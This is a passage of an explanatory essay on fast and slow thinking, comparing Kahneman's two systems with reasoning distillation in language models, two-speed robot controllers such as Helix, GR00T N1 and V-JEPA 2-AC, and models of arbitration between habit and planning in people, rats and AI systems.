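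When asked to join the last letters of several words, Llama 2 got 30% right answering directly and 44.5% with the slow method. After distillation, it got 98% right answering directly. It still scored 87.5% when the teacher's answers weren't filtered by majority vote, so filtering out the teacher's mistakes explains only a small part of the improvement. Practice with the task explains some of the rest, since training on the model's own quick answers, filtered by majority vote, raised the score to 69.5%.

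The method failed on mathematical word problems. Only about 57% of the answers in the training set for these problems were correct, which probably hurt performance. A word problem may also need more consecutive steps than the network can carry out without writing anything down. If so, practice can make some reasoning automatic but can't remove the need for working memory in every task.

Developers now often distil the reasoning along with the answer. DeepSeek used examples produced with R1 to train smaller models, which then outperformed the ordinary versions of the same models. The smaller models still write a chain of thought, so this kind of distillation copies a slow process into a smaller network instead of producing a fast process. The copy can also differ from the original in less obvious ways. Hu and Wang report that the correlation between chain length and people's response times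 fell from 0.64 in the original models to 0.34 in models trained to imitate them.

Learning to reason may also improve a model's quick answers without a separate round of distillation. In *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues found that reasoning models can outperform ordinary models on hard problems while using little more computation than an immediate answer requires. Ordinary models did badly when they had to rely on their own reasoning, and Jiang and colleagues use this difference to explain why copying a strong model's chains of reasoning into a weaker model often fails.

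*Program Distillation* (2026) goes further and turns a language model's reasoning into ordinary programs. Producing them can take many rounds of candidate programs (Claude Opus 5 needed 645), but the finished programs run without a language model. The paper calls these programs System 0 and classes chains of thought as System 2. It associates world models with System 1, whereas the reinforcement-learning mapping assigns them to System 2.

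## What do the "System 1" and "System 2" of a robot do?

Slow deliberation can be a bigger problem for a robot than for a language model, because a robot often has to act while things around it are moving, whereas a language model's question stays the same while it writes. Several robot makers call the fast and slow parts of their controllers System 1 and System 2. In a 2022 design by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, System 1 is a policy and System 2 is a planner. In humanoid robots from Figure and NVIDIA, the two systems are neural networks that run at different speeds.

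### LeCun's two modes

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed a machine with two ways of choosing an action, which he named Mode-1 and Mode-2 by analogy with Kahneman's systems. In both modes, a perception module first turns the sensor readings into an estimate of the current state, s[0]. In Mode-1, a policy A then gives the action in a single pass:

a[0] = A(s[0])

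In Mode-2, the machine searches for the sequence of actions a[0], …, a[T−1] that minimizes the total predicted cost:

F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]), where s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

Pred is the world model, and T is the number of steps it looks ahead. C(s) is the cost of being in a state, and works like a reward with the sign reversed. It has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The intrinsic cost, IC, measures immediate discomfort, such as a low battery or too much force on a joint, and the designers set it permanently. The trainable cost, TC, is a network that learns to predict later intrinsic costs. It serves as a cached value and lets the machine stop predicting after T steps.

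Suppose a robot can reach for a cup by going straight past a glass or around it. The world model predicts that the straight route will knock over the glass, with costs of 2, 8 and 8 over three steps. The detour has costs of 4, 3 and 0. The totals are 18 and 7, so the robot chooses the detour, although its first step has a higher cost. It carries out only that first step, looks at the scene again and repeats the calculation. Engineers call this model-predictive control, and LeCun traces it to the 1950s. In his version, the machine learns the world model and part of the cost.

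LeCun designed every module so that the machine can calculate how a small change to each action would change the total cost. It can then adjust all the actions together, so it doesn't have to try sequences one at a time. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) distinguishes the design from reinforcement learning partly because the machine can work out the future cost of an action without taking it. This distinguishes the design from model-free reinforcement learning, but MuZero, which also uses reinforcement learning, predicts rewards inside a learned model too.

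The machine has only one world model, so it can use Mode-2 for only one task at a time, but it can run several Mode-1 policies at once. This gives a computational reason for Kahneman's observation that effortful activities disrupt one another. The machine can train a Mode-1 policy on the results of Mode-2, using the same kind of distillation as in Hex. The trained policy can then act alone or supply the first guess for the next search.

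LeCun also included a configurator, a module that prepares the others for the current task. It can direct perception towards certain features, much as a person can decide to look for white hair in a crowd. AlphaZero's search can't do this, so LeCun's design covers more of Kahneman's System 2 than planning alone does. But his position paper left largely open the central problem of how to train the world model. LeCun still favours finding actions by optimizing over a predictive model, as he explains in a conversation with James Manyika, *Learning Abstractions* (2026).

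### Controllers with two speeds

Vision-language models (VLMs), which are trained on images and text from the internet, recognise a wide range of objects and instructions but are too slow to control a robot's fingers. Small policies are fast enough but generalise little beyond their training tasks. Figure's *Helix* (2025) describes a controller that combines the two, calling the VLM System 2 and the policy System 1. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) uses the same names for the parts of its robot model and cites Kahneman's book.

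| Part | Input | Output | Parameters | Rate per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Helix, System 2** | Camera images, wrist and finger positions, instruction | One list of numbers describing the task | 7 billion | 7–9 updates |
| **Helix, System 1** | The same images and positions, plus System 2's list | Targets for wrists, fingers, torso and head | 80 million | 200 updates |
| **GR00T N1, System 2** | Camera images, instruction | Features from a middle layer of the VLM | 1.34 billion | 10 updates |
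| **GR00T N1, System 1** | System 2's features, state of the robot's body | Movements in batches of 16 | About 0.86 billion | 120 actions |

When someone tells a robot running Helix to "pick up the desert item", it picks up a toy cactus. System 2 connects deserts with cacti, and System 1 guides the hand. System 1 issues between 22 and 29 commands for every update from System 2, always using the latest update. Figure trained the two networks together on about 500 hours of recordings of people operating robots remotely. Training reduced the difference between the networks' movements and the operators', so both networks learned by imitation, not from rewards.

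GR00T N1's System 1 also learned to reproduce recorded movements, but it produces them in a more roundabout way. It starts with 16 random actions and corrects the whole batch four times:

A ← A + ¼ × V(φ, A, q)

Here A is the batch of actions, φ is the features from System 2, q is the state of the robot's body, and V is the correction the network computes. The network has learned to turn random numbers into the kind of movement a demonstrator would make. The formula has no term for what the actions would do or how good the result would be, so the repeated correction is not a search for a better sequence like Mode-2's, though it may look like one.

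Figure extended its design in January 2026. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, System 1 now also takes input from touch sensors and palm cameras, and controls the whole body, still 200 times a second. Below it, System 0, a 10-million-parameter network, turns System 1's targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced. System 0 learned in simulation to follow more than 1,000 hours of human movement, and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. With this controller, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions without help.

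*Fast-in-Slow*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, instead puts the fast controller inside the slow model, because a separate System 1 can't make full use of the VLM's knowledge.

### Does the robot's System 2 plan?

Mode-2 counts as planning under the definition Bush and colleagues used for Sokoban, because it chooses between possible action sequences based on their predicted consequences. Neither Helix nor GR00T N1 has such a step. In both, System 2 interprets the scene and the instruction, then passes a signal to the faster controller.

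GR00T N1's controller takes its features from the twelfth layer of the VLM (System 2), before the VLM has finished computing an answer. *GR00T N1* reports that this was faster and led to more successful movements than using the last layer. The robot therefore moves without the VLM writing a plan, let alone comparing several, although NVIDIA wrote on its developer site that System 2 enables robots to "plan the right actions".

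It is less clear whether System 2 plans in the newer models. Helix 02's System 2 puts behaviours in order, such as walking to the dishwasher and then opening it. GR00T N1.7, a 3-billion-parameter model released in April 2026, uses a VLM built for reasoning, Cosmos-Reason2-2B. NVIDIA (2026) says this VLM handles "task decomposition and multi-step reasoning" and sends high-level action tokens to System 1. Dividing a job into steps is part of what people mean by planning, but a network can learn the usual order of steps from examples without predicting what would happen in another order. It might also plan internally, as the Sokoban network does, but only experiments like those on Sokoban could show this.

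So the makers use the names to distinguish the two parts by speed and abstraction, and both parts are policies in the sense used for the mapping. The names don't fit Kahneman's division very well either. He assigned recognising a scene and understanding simple sentences to System 1, whereas these robots do both in System 2. Helix's System 2 also updates about every eighth of a second, which is close to the tenth of a second that Bengio gave for human System 1.

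The robots' System 2 does share one job with Kahneman's, which is to set a task for a more automatic process. It can change what the robot does as soon as someone gives a new instruction, without retraining. But a robot told to "go right" only needs to understand the words, whereas the planner in the spoiled-food example has to work out for itself that it should go right when it learns that the food on the left has spoiled.

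A world model can still help train such a robot. For GR00T N1, NVIDIA started with 88 hours of recordings of its own robots and used video-generating models to produce 827 hours of new footage. The new footage shows robots carrying out instructions that nobody had demonstrated. The finished controller doesn't generate these videos when it acts, so it belongs in the top right of the earlier table, among agents that look up their actions but learned them with a world model's help.

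Better training can also produce some of the flexibility that people expect from System 2. In September 2026, Figure tested Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes that were absent from its training data. The robots had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. They had practised these chores elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new. A trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The Chinese news report *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* (华尔街见闻) gives a success rate of 56%, compared with 9% for a model that had the same design and task training but hadn't first been trained on recordings of human behaviour. Since the two models differed only in this early training, extra deliberation doesn't explain the improvement.

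### A robot that plans with a learned world model

LeCun and his colleagues at Meta built V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot controller much closer to Mode-2 (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, *V-JEPA 2*, 2025). They first trained a network to predict hidden parts of videos, using more than a million hours of footage. They then trained a second network, with 300 million parameters, on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Given the current scene and a movement of the arm, the second network predicts the list of numbers that the first network would use to represent the next scene, rather than an image of it.

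A person gives the robot a photograph of the goal. The robot then looks for the actions that minimize

E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

z represents the current camera image, z_goal represents the photograph, and s is the position, orientation and opening of the gripper. P is the scene the world model predicts after T actions. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. LeCun's formula adds up the costs of all the states along the way, whereas this one uses only the cost of the last state.

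The program looks for a good action by drawing 800 actions at random, predicting the result of each and keeping the best ones. It then draws 800 more from around those and repeats the process, for ten rounds in all. The robot carries out the chosen action, takes a new image and starts again.

Assran and colleagues tested the planner on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained to imitate recorded movements. The table shows average success rates, from ten trials of each task in each laboratory.

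| Task | Octo (policy) | V-JEPA 2-AC (planner) |
|---|---|---|
| **Reach a position** | 100% | 100% |
| **Grasp a cup / a box** | 15% / 0% | 65% / 25% |
| **Move while holding a cup / a box** | 15% / 70% | 75% / 75% |
| **Pick up and place a cup / a box** | 15% / 10% | 80% / 65% |

The planner did better at most tasks that involved an object, but this doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because the two systems also had different networks and training. The planner's world model could learn from failed attempts as well as successful ones, since both show what a movement does. The percentages are also rough, as the planner had a higher success rate at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it, even though placing it requires a grasp.

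V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to plan each action on one graphics processor. A planner based on Cosmos, an NVIDIA model that predicts video, took four minutes per action while considering a tenth as many possible actions, and it never succeeded at picking up and placing an object. V-JEPA 2-AC needed about 2 milliseconds for each possible action it considered and Cosmos about 300, which shows how much time a planner can save by not predicting every visual detail.

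Even so, V-JEPA 2-AC looked only one action ahead in this comparison. To pick up and place an object, it needed photographs of two intermediate stages, the object in the gripper and then the object near its destination. It worked towards the first for four actions, the second for ten and the final goal for four. People had therefore divided the task into steps and ordered them in advance. Helix 02's System 2 orders the steps itself, but it lacks V-JEPA 2-AC's built-in search over outcomes.

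Assran and colleagues expect longer plans to be difficult because errors build up from one prediction to the next and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. The planner was also sensitive to the camera's position, and they tried several positions by hand before they found one that worked.

### When the world moves while the robot thinks

V-JEPA 2-AC chooses each action for the scene as it was 16 seconds earlier. A cup sliding at one centimetre per second would move 16 centimetres in that time, but the arm can move at most about 13 centimetres per action. The goal photograph would also be out of date, because it shows the gripper holding the cup in its original position. The planner can accept a new goal without retraining, but it works only if the objects stay still while it calculates.

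Helix handles the sliding cup much better. Its System 1 sends a new command every 5 milliseconds, so the hand can follow the cup while System 2 is still processing an older image. System 2's signal always arrives slightly late, so Figure trained System 1 with the same delay. GR00T N1 performs 120 actions per second but probably reacts more slowly than that. A batch of 16 actions takes 63.9 milliseconds to compute and about 133 to carry out, so a robot that finishes every batch would respond to new images only about seven or eight times a second.

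In exchange for this speed, neither design checks where a movement will lead. If the cup slides behind a glass, Helix may reach around the glass because its training included similar situations, or it may knock the glass over. A Mode-2 planner with an accurate world model could predict the accident even if no demonstrator had faced it, provided it finished calculating in time.

More computing power would shorten the delay, and Assran and colleagues suggest other ways to save time, such as considering fewer actions or training a policy inside the world model to give the search a better starting point. An engineer could also replace Helix's VLM with a planner that sends a new goal every few seconds, while a fast policy handles small movements in between. The policy would then be System 1 and the planner System 2, but the robot would still reach for the wrong place if the goal became outdated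 before the next plan was ready.

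## What decides when to act at once and when to deliberate?

Figure's engineers fixed in advance how often each part of the Helix controller runs. But a person or program that can act either from habit or from a plan has to choose between them case by case. Researchers use the term **arbitration** for the process that decides whether the fast or the slow system controls an action.

### The less uncertain system takes control

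Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that both systems estimate the value of each action and that the agent uses whichever estimate is less uncertain. Uncertainty here is the variance of the estimate, or how widely the plausible values spread around the best guess. If the agent knows that a reward arrives with a probability of exactly 50%, the reward's unpredictability doesn't make the estimate uncertain.

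Cached values are uncertain mainly because experience is limited. A reward also changes the values of earlier actions slowly, working back one action at a time, as with the food behind the shed door. The planner makes better use of limited experience because correcting its model immediately changes the value of every action that depends on the corrected part. But each step of a search adds some error, since a real planner can't examine every branch.

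Suppose an agent has taken the left path to food five times. The planner values the path at 10, give or take 1, while the cached value is 7, give or take 3, so the agent uses the planner's estimate. After 200 trips, the cached value is 10, give or take 0.5, but the planner's estimate is still uncertain by 1 because searching adds error, so the agent uses the cached value instead. If the food then spoils, the planner computes a value of 0, but the agent still goes left because the cached value remains more certain.

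In simulations, this rule made lever pressing goal-directed after moderate training and habitual after long training. It also explained two cases in which actions stay goal-directed even after long training. The first is when a rat puts its head into the food tray after pressing the lever. This action is one step closer to the food, so planning it involves less error, and the planner stayed in control. Real rats showed the same pattern, although the evidence for it was weaker. In the second case, rats learn two actions for two foods. They get less experience of each action, so the cached values remain more uncertain than the planner's.

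Experiments on brain damage support the idea that the two systems can each work alone. Rats that have lost the dopamine supply to one part of the striatum stay goal-directed even after long training. Damage to certain other regions, including part of the prefrontal cortex, makes even moderately trained rats ignore devaluation.

A later version of the rule measures each system's reliability by the size of its recent prediction errors. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* tested how reliability combines with task difficulty. People planned more as the task became more complex, but fell back on model-free control when they were also very uncertain about the task's states. A planner with an unreliable model also has uncertain value estimates, so this result fits the original idea.

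### When is planning worth the time?

Uncertainty alone doesn't show whether a better estimate would be useful. If one path is certainly worth 10 and the other is worth somewhere between 1 and 3, finding out the exact figure would not change the choice. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, therefore proposed that an agent should work out an action's value only if

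VPI > R × t

VPI is the value of perfect information, the average gain from knowing the action's true value before choosing. *R* is the average reward per second the agent has recently earned, and *t* is the planning time in seconds. The product *Rt* is the reward the agent could have earned by acting instead of thinking.

Suppose the cached values are again 10 for left and 6 for right, but the 6 is an average over a 20% chance that the right path is worth 14 and an 80% chance that it is worth 4. If planning reveals 14, the agent switches to the right path and gains 4. If it reveals 4, the agent goes left as it would have anyway and gains nothing. The value of the information is therefore 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. If the agent usually earns a reward of 0.3 per second, it gives up 0.6 by planning for 2 seconds, so it should plan. If it usually earns 0.5 per second, it gives up 1.0, so it should act at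 once.

The same calculation applies to the favourite, except that information about it is useful only if it might be worse than the second-best option. The calculation requires an estimate of how uncertain the cached values are, so the fast system in this model stores a range of possible values for each action instead of a single number.

Keramati and colleagues simulated a devaluation test after 40 and after 240 training trials. After 40, planning was still worth the time it took, and the agent's preference for the lever disappeared as soon as the food became harmful. After 240, the agent had long since stopped planning, so it kept pressing. But it received no food during the test, which lowered its average reward, so it gave up less by taking time to plan. Its cached values also moved closer together. Eventually planning became worthwhile again, and the agent stopped favoring the lever.

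The two rules make different predictions when two actions lead to different rewards. In the model of Keramati and colleagues, two equally good options remain worth comparing because either might have become slightly better, but if one is clearly better, the agent should form a habit. Under the rule based on uncertainty, the difference between the rewards doesn't affect which system takes control. An experimenter could test these predictions by training rats extensively on two foods, one much better than the other, and then devaluing the better one.

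Keramati and colleagues' model also accounts for some patterns in how long people take to choose. People respond more slowly when a task is new, speed up with practice, and slow down again after the correct answers change. Beginners also take longer when they have more options, and practice removes this difference. But beginners' response time grows with the logarithm of the number of options, whereas the model predicts linear growth.

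The rule's most questionable assumption is that planning always reveals the true value. The rule also relies only on information stored in the fast system. Suppose somebody tells a well-practised agent that the food on the left has spoiled. The agent's cached values and their uncertainty do not change, so the rule does not trigger planning, and the agent walks to the spoiled food. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not respond to changes that affect only the planner, such as a spoken instruction.

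### Do people weigh costs and benefits?

In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017) tested whether people plan more when planning earns more reward. They used the original two-step task, in which planning earns no more than model-free learning, and the revised version, in which it earns more. At the start of each trial, participants saw a cue showing whether the rewards would be ordinary or five times as large.

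The table shows the median weight on planning, *w*, at each level of reward. The effect size *d* is the average change in *w* divided by how much that change varied between people.

| Task | People | *w*, ordinary rewards | *w*, fivefold rewards | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Revised: planning earns more** | 98 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| **Original: planning earns no more** | 100 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

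The increase in planning was modest but reliable in the revised task. In the original task, the median also rose, but the average change within individuals was indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the original task had not simply ignored the cue, because higher rewards made people choose less randomly in both tasks, with an effect size of 0.40. These figures come from a supplementary analysis that allowed every feature of people's behaviour to change with the stakes, so the effect on planning should not have been inflated by people concentrating better in general.

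A rule based only on uncertainty doesn't predict this, because larger rewards make neither system more accurate. The rule of Keramati and colleagues could predict more planning at higher stakes if the agent multiplied its cached values by five, which would raise the value of the information in the fork example from 0.8 to 4.0. But because the rule assumes that planning reveals the true values, it would predict more planning in the original task too.

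Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, propose that people learn how much reward each system earns in a particular task and subtract a cost for the effort of planning. In simplified form, a person plans if

stakes × (reward from planning − reward from habit) > cost of planning

Suppose planning earns 0.1 points more per trial at ordinary stakes, and its effort is equivalent to losing 0.3 points. Planning is then worthwhile if the stakes are five times higher, because its advantage grows to 0.5 points, but not at ordinary stakes. In the original two-step task, planning has about zero advantage, so raising the stakes fivefold still leaves the advantage at about zero.

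The experiment by Held and colleagues suggests that people can learn this advantage from experience. It split 140 participants doing the revised task into two groups. For the first group, the starting pair of options changed on 80% of trials, so participants benefited from applying what they had learned from one pair to the other. For the second group, the same pair came up again on 80% of trials, and repeating a rewarded choice usually worked. After 125 trials, both groups did another 125 in which the pair changed half the time. The first group planned more, with an effect size of 0.4, although nobody had told the participants about the difference.

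Learning the advantage also avoids a regress. An agent that carefully calculates whether a careful calculation is worthwhile has already used some of the effort it was trying to save, and it would need another calculation to decide whether to do the first. Keramati and colleagues answer that a short formula gives the value of information much faster than a search would. Kool and colleagues instead suggest that model-free learning stores a value for using each system. The decision to plan would then be something like a habit, such as a commuter's habit of checking the traffic before leaving work.

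None of these experiments identifies a separate arbitrator in the brain. *Hierarchical Action Control* notes that researchers still don't know whether one regulates the two systems. Even without one, the balance could shift because one system responds sooner or more strongly.

### When the systems cooperate

Arbitration chooses between the two systems' answers, but one system can also help the other produce a better answer. Kool and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment that tested whether people rehearse like a Dyna agent, which uses imagined experience to update its cached values. In the first of three rooms, participants chose A or B, and each choice led to a different room. They first learned that A was the better choice. They then practised only in the two later rooms, where they learned that the room A led to was now worth less than the other. When they returned to the first room, many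 switched to B, although they had not gone from the first room to a later one since the rewards changed. The experimenters had told them that only the first choice would count at this stage, so a planner would have had no reason to switch.

A demanding second task reduced the switching if people did it while learning about the later rooms. It had no effect during the final choices, and a short rest before those choices increased the switching. This suggests that people did the slow work before the choice and then relied on updated cached values.

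The fast system can also shorten a plan. A person can look a few steps ahead and then use a cached value for the rest. AlphaGo Zero's search uses its network in the same way. In a three-step version of the two-step task, people's choices reflected planning for the second step and cached values for the third. Under time pressure, people relied on cached values for both.

Cached values can even determine what a person plans for. A journalist knows from experience that getting interviews is usually worthwhile, and does not compare this with every other way to spend the morning. The journalist chooses the goal by habit but still has to plan how to reach it, because interviewing a president takes a different plan from interviewing a dissident.

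Krueger and Griffiths (2018), in *Shaping Model-Free Reinforcement-Learning with Model-Based Pseudorewards*, proposed that a planner could guide a model-free learner by adding small rewards and penalties. For a move from state *s* to state *s′*, the learner receives an extra

F = γ × V(s′) − V(s)

V is the planner's estimate of a state's value, and γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the goal is worth 1. A square one step from the goal then has a value of 1, a square two steps away 0.95, and a square three steps away about 0.90. An agent that moves from two steps away to one receives an extra reward of 0.95 × 1 − 0.95 = 0. If it instead moves to three steps away, it receives about −0.09, so it learns of the mistake at once rather than after reaching the goal. An earlier theorem guarantees that extra rewards of this form do not change which policy is best.

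In a simulated maze whose exit was 24 steps from the start, an agent learned the shortest route on its first attempt once the planner had updated its estimates 24 times. The method also needed less computing time than Dyna. Krueger and Griffiths suggest that guilt may work this way, by making a slice of pie immediately less rewarding to someone on a diet. They tested the method only in simulations, so its application to emotions is speculative.

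### What alerts System 2?

In Kahneman's account, System 1 runs by default, and System 2 steps in when System 1 runs into trouble. Sometimes the trouble is obvious, as when no answer to 27 × 14 comes to mind or a lamp jumps. But in the bat-and-ball puzzle, the wrong answer, 10 cents, comes to mind easily and nothing happens to contradict it, so System 2 may not step in.

De Neys (2023) argues in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* that the usual explanation is circular. In that explanation, System 2 monitors System 1's answers and intervenes when one conflicts with its own reasoning. But System 2 would already have to be active to detect the conflict that is supposed to activate it. In the bat-and-ball problem, for example, it would have to work out that the answer is 5 cents before it could notice that 10 cents is wrong.

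De Neys considers several ways to repair the theory and finds a fault in each:

- **System 2 constantly makes a low-effort check.** If this check can find the correct answer, the puzzle needs no hard thinking. If it can't, it has nothing to compare with 10 cents.
- **A third system compares the answers.** It still has to wait for System 2 to produce one.
- **Both systems always run.** This wastes effort on easy problems. The fast answer must also either wait for the slow one or go unchecked.
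- **People never notice the conflict.** This explains those who answer 10 cents but not those who answer 5.

His own solution is to drop the assumption that only deliberation can produce the correct answer. In some experiments, people answer a problem twice, first under time pressure or while holding something else in memory, then with unlimited time. Most people whose final answer is correct also gave it the first time. People who give the typical wrong answer often take longer and feel less confident than they do on similar problems without a conflict, as if they had some sense of the alternative. In a separate large study, preventing deliberation lowered accuracy on a range of such problems only from about 62% to 52%.

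De Neys therefore proposes that System 1 can produce several intuitions of different strengths, including ones that follow logic or probability. If one is much stronger than the others, the person accepts it. If two are about equally strong, the person feels uncertain and starts to deliberate. For example, strengths of 0.9 and 0.2 would lead to an immediate answer, while 0.6 and 0.5 would lead to deliberation. Deliberation can strengthen one of the answers or produce a new one, and it stops once the uncertainty falls far enough. The signal to start deliberating depends only on intuitions the person already has, so the explanation is not circular.

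This resembles Keramati and colleagues' rule, in which planning is most valuable when the fast system's estimates for two actions overlap. Both accounts have the same weakness, which is that nothing prompts a person to question a wrong intuition if it has no strong competitor.

Researchers also dispute how logical these intuitions are. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* argues that whether someone has a "logical intuition" depends on the person and the problem. A person might notice that a conclusion fits poorly with their background knowledge without sensing whether it follows from the premises. This could explain why some studies found no sign that people detect a conflict. De Neys's mechanism could still work with such intuitions, but it would be a less reliable guide to when an answer needs checking.

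The same mechanism may apply to habits. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* examined choices in which a practised sequence of actions could conflict with the current goal. Conflict affected performance even when people had very little time. The paper suggests that a fast process detects the conflict and adjusts the habit's influence, without needing a separate deliberate system.

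### How much should a program search?

Game-playing programs often use a fixed amount of search for every move instead of deciding when to deliberate. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move in its training games, whether the position was difficult or had only one sensible move. Moerland and colleagues found the best number of simulations for each of their control tasks, but they also kept that number the same for every decision within a task.

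A program such as Leela Chess Zero can save time by stopping once further search cannot change its choice. Suppose it plans to run 1,600 simulations and play the move it has tried most often. If the leading move has been tried 1,000 times after 1,200 simulations and its closest rival 100 times, the remaining 400 simulations can't change the result. In Keramati and colleagues' terms, the value of more information is then zero. Their full rule would also stop the search when the expected gain was small but the time was valuable.

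SOFAI, short for "slow and fast AI", makes arbitration the job of a separate controller. Francesca Rossi and her colleagues developed it from the proposal by Booch and colleagues. A fast solver that relies on past experience first suggests an answer and reports how confident it is. The controller then makes up to two checks:

1. It accepts the answer if the fast solver is confident enough and has done well on earlier problems, or if there is no time for anything else.
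2. Otherwise, it estimates whether a slow solver's answer would be enough of an improvement to justify the extra cost. If so, it runs the slow solver.

In simulations of an agent crossing a grid with penalties, SOFAI relied more on the slow solver at first and more on the fast one as it gained experience. The models of habit predict the same shift.

The design avoids the circularity that De Neys criticizes because the controller can check the fast solver's confidence and past record before the slow solver starts. It can still go wrong when a new problem resembles old ones but needs a different answer, since the fast solver may have high confidence and an excellent record.

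### Language models that set their own reasoning length

A reasoning model has to decide when to stop writing its chain of thought and answer. DeepSeek-R1's reward did not depend on length, so if an extra check raised the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 90.1%, the check was worth making however long it took. In Keramati and colleagues' terms, time had no value. In Hanna and Corrado's thought MDPs, each thought delays the reward, and the discount makes a delayed reward worth less.

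One result is overthinking, which means continuing to reason after more reasoning has stopped being useful. One example is the competition problems on which reasoning models used several times as many tokens as an ordinary model. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler example, in which the model QwQ-32B-Preview was asked for the sum of 2 and 3 and worked out the answer 13 times in one response.

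The same kind of model can also underthink, by abandoning a promising approach too soon. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that incorrect responses to hard problems were on average 225% longer than correct ones and changed approach far more often. More than 70% of the incorrect responses contained at least one approach that could have led to the right answer. Harder problems would produce both longer responses and more errors anyway, so the extra length alone is weak evidence of underthinking. But discouraging the model from writing words that introduce a new approach improved its accuracy without retraining, which suggests that some of the switching was harmful.

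A response can therefore be too long overall and still contain too little reasoning about the approach that matters. To avoid this, the model needs to decide which line of thought to continue as well as when to stop, just as tree search decides how to divide its simulations between moves.

Developers have tried to make reasoning length depend on the question. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router, a separate component that sent each question to either a fast model or a reasoning model. OpenAI trained the router partly on which answers users preferred and how often the answers were correct. The router resembles SOFAI's controller, except that it chooses before the fast model has answered. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could instead decide itself whether to reason before answering and for how long.

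Another method is to charge for length during training. Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 (2025) compared several responses to the same question and gave each correct one a bonus of

0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

If the responses range from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, a correct one gets a bonus of 0.5 at 1,000 tokens, nothing at 3,000 and a penalty of 0.5 at 5,000. An incorrect response can receive the same penalty for being long but no bonus for being short, so the model does not learn to give quick wrong answers. Moonshot multiplied the bonus or penalty by a weight before adding it to the ordinary reward.

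A length penalty reduces the reward for long answers, so training should favour extra reasoning only where it improves accuracy enough to outweigh the penalty. The model learns which kinds of question merit a long answer, much as Kool and colleagues suggest that people learn when planning is worthwhile, so it doesn't have to calculate this each time. Consistent with this, Hu and Wang found that models write different amounts for different kinds of problem, largely regardless of the effort setting.

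But Moonshot's penalty does not take account of the stakes. If every wrong answer counts the same in training, the model loses as much reward for a wrong quiz answer as for a wrong drug dose. Participants in Kool and colleagues' experiment planned more when the same decision was worth five times as much. To get a similar response from a language model, developers would have to vary the reward for a correct answer during training, or users would have to indicate what is at stake. GPT-5's router allowed a simple version of the second option, since users could make it more likely to choose the reasoning model by writing "think hard about this".

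## Are there two kinds of thinking, or one scale?

Arbitration between a fast system and a slow one makes sense only if people have two systems. Some psychologists accept that thoughts differ in speed, effort, awareness and control, but doubt that these differences occur together consistently enough to divide thinking into two kinds. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because some algorithms fall between looking up a cached value and planning.

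### Do the features go together?

Summaries of dual-process theory often list opposite features in two columns, with fast, effortless, unconscious and automatic in one and slow, effortful, conscious and controlled in the other. Keren and Schul (2009), in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, questioned whether such theories are coherent and whether the evidence supports them. They doubted that the features occur together as consistently as two separate systems would require. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer later pointed out that six two-valued features allow 64 combinations, of which a strict two-system theory predicts only two.

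Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, argue that psychologists should stop sorting mental processes into two types. They consider four features: whether a person is aware of a process, whether it needs little attention, whether the person intends it and whether they can control it. They say that nobody has shown these features to be correlated and that there are good reasons to expect no correlation.

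The blog post *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* recounts an example based on the bat-and-ball puzzle. The first answer people think of, 10 cents, is uncontrollable, because no experiment has made them think of 8 or 13 cents instead. It is also intentional, because it comes to mind only when someone is trying to solve the puzzle. So Kahneman's best-known example of a System 1 error has one feature from the System 1 list and one from the System 2 list. A defender of the two lists could reply that people intend to solve the puzzle, not to think of 10 cents, but then "intentional" needs a more careful definition than the lists give it.

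Evans and Stanovich (2013) had already conceded much of this in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*. Both had stopped using the names System 1 and System 2, which suggest exactly two systems in the brain. They prefer the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processes, and they separate the features that define each type from those that often accompany it.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Defining features** | Runs by itself once something triggers it; does not need working memory | Needs working memory; allows decoupling and mental simulation |
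| **Typical correlates** | Fast, parallel, unconscious, associative | Slow, one step at a time, conscious, rule-based |

On this view, a fast conscious process does not contradict the theory. Slowness and step-by-step processing are correlates of using working memory, which holds only a little at once, so a process that depends on it tends to take one step at a time and therefore to be slow.

Evans and Stanovich also accept that some aspects of thinking vary along a scale. A person can check an argument slowly and carefully, quickly and casually, or anywhere in between. But they place this scale within Type 2, since even a careless check uses working memory.

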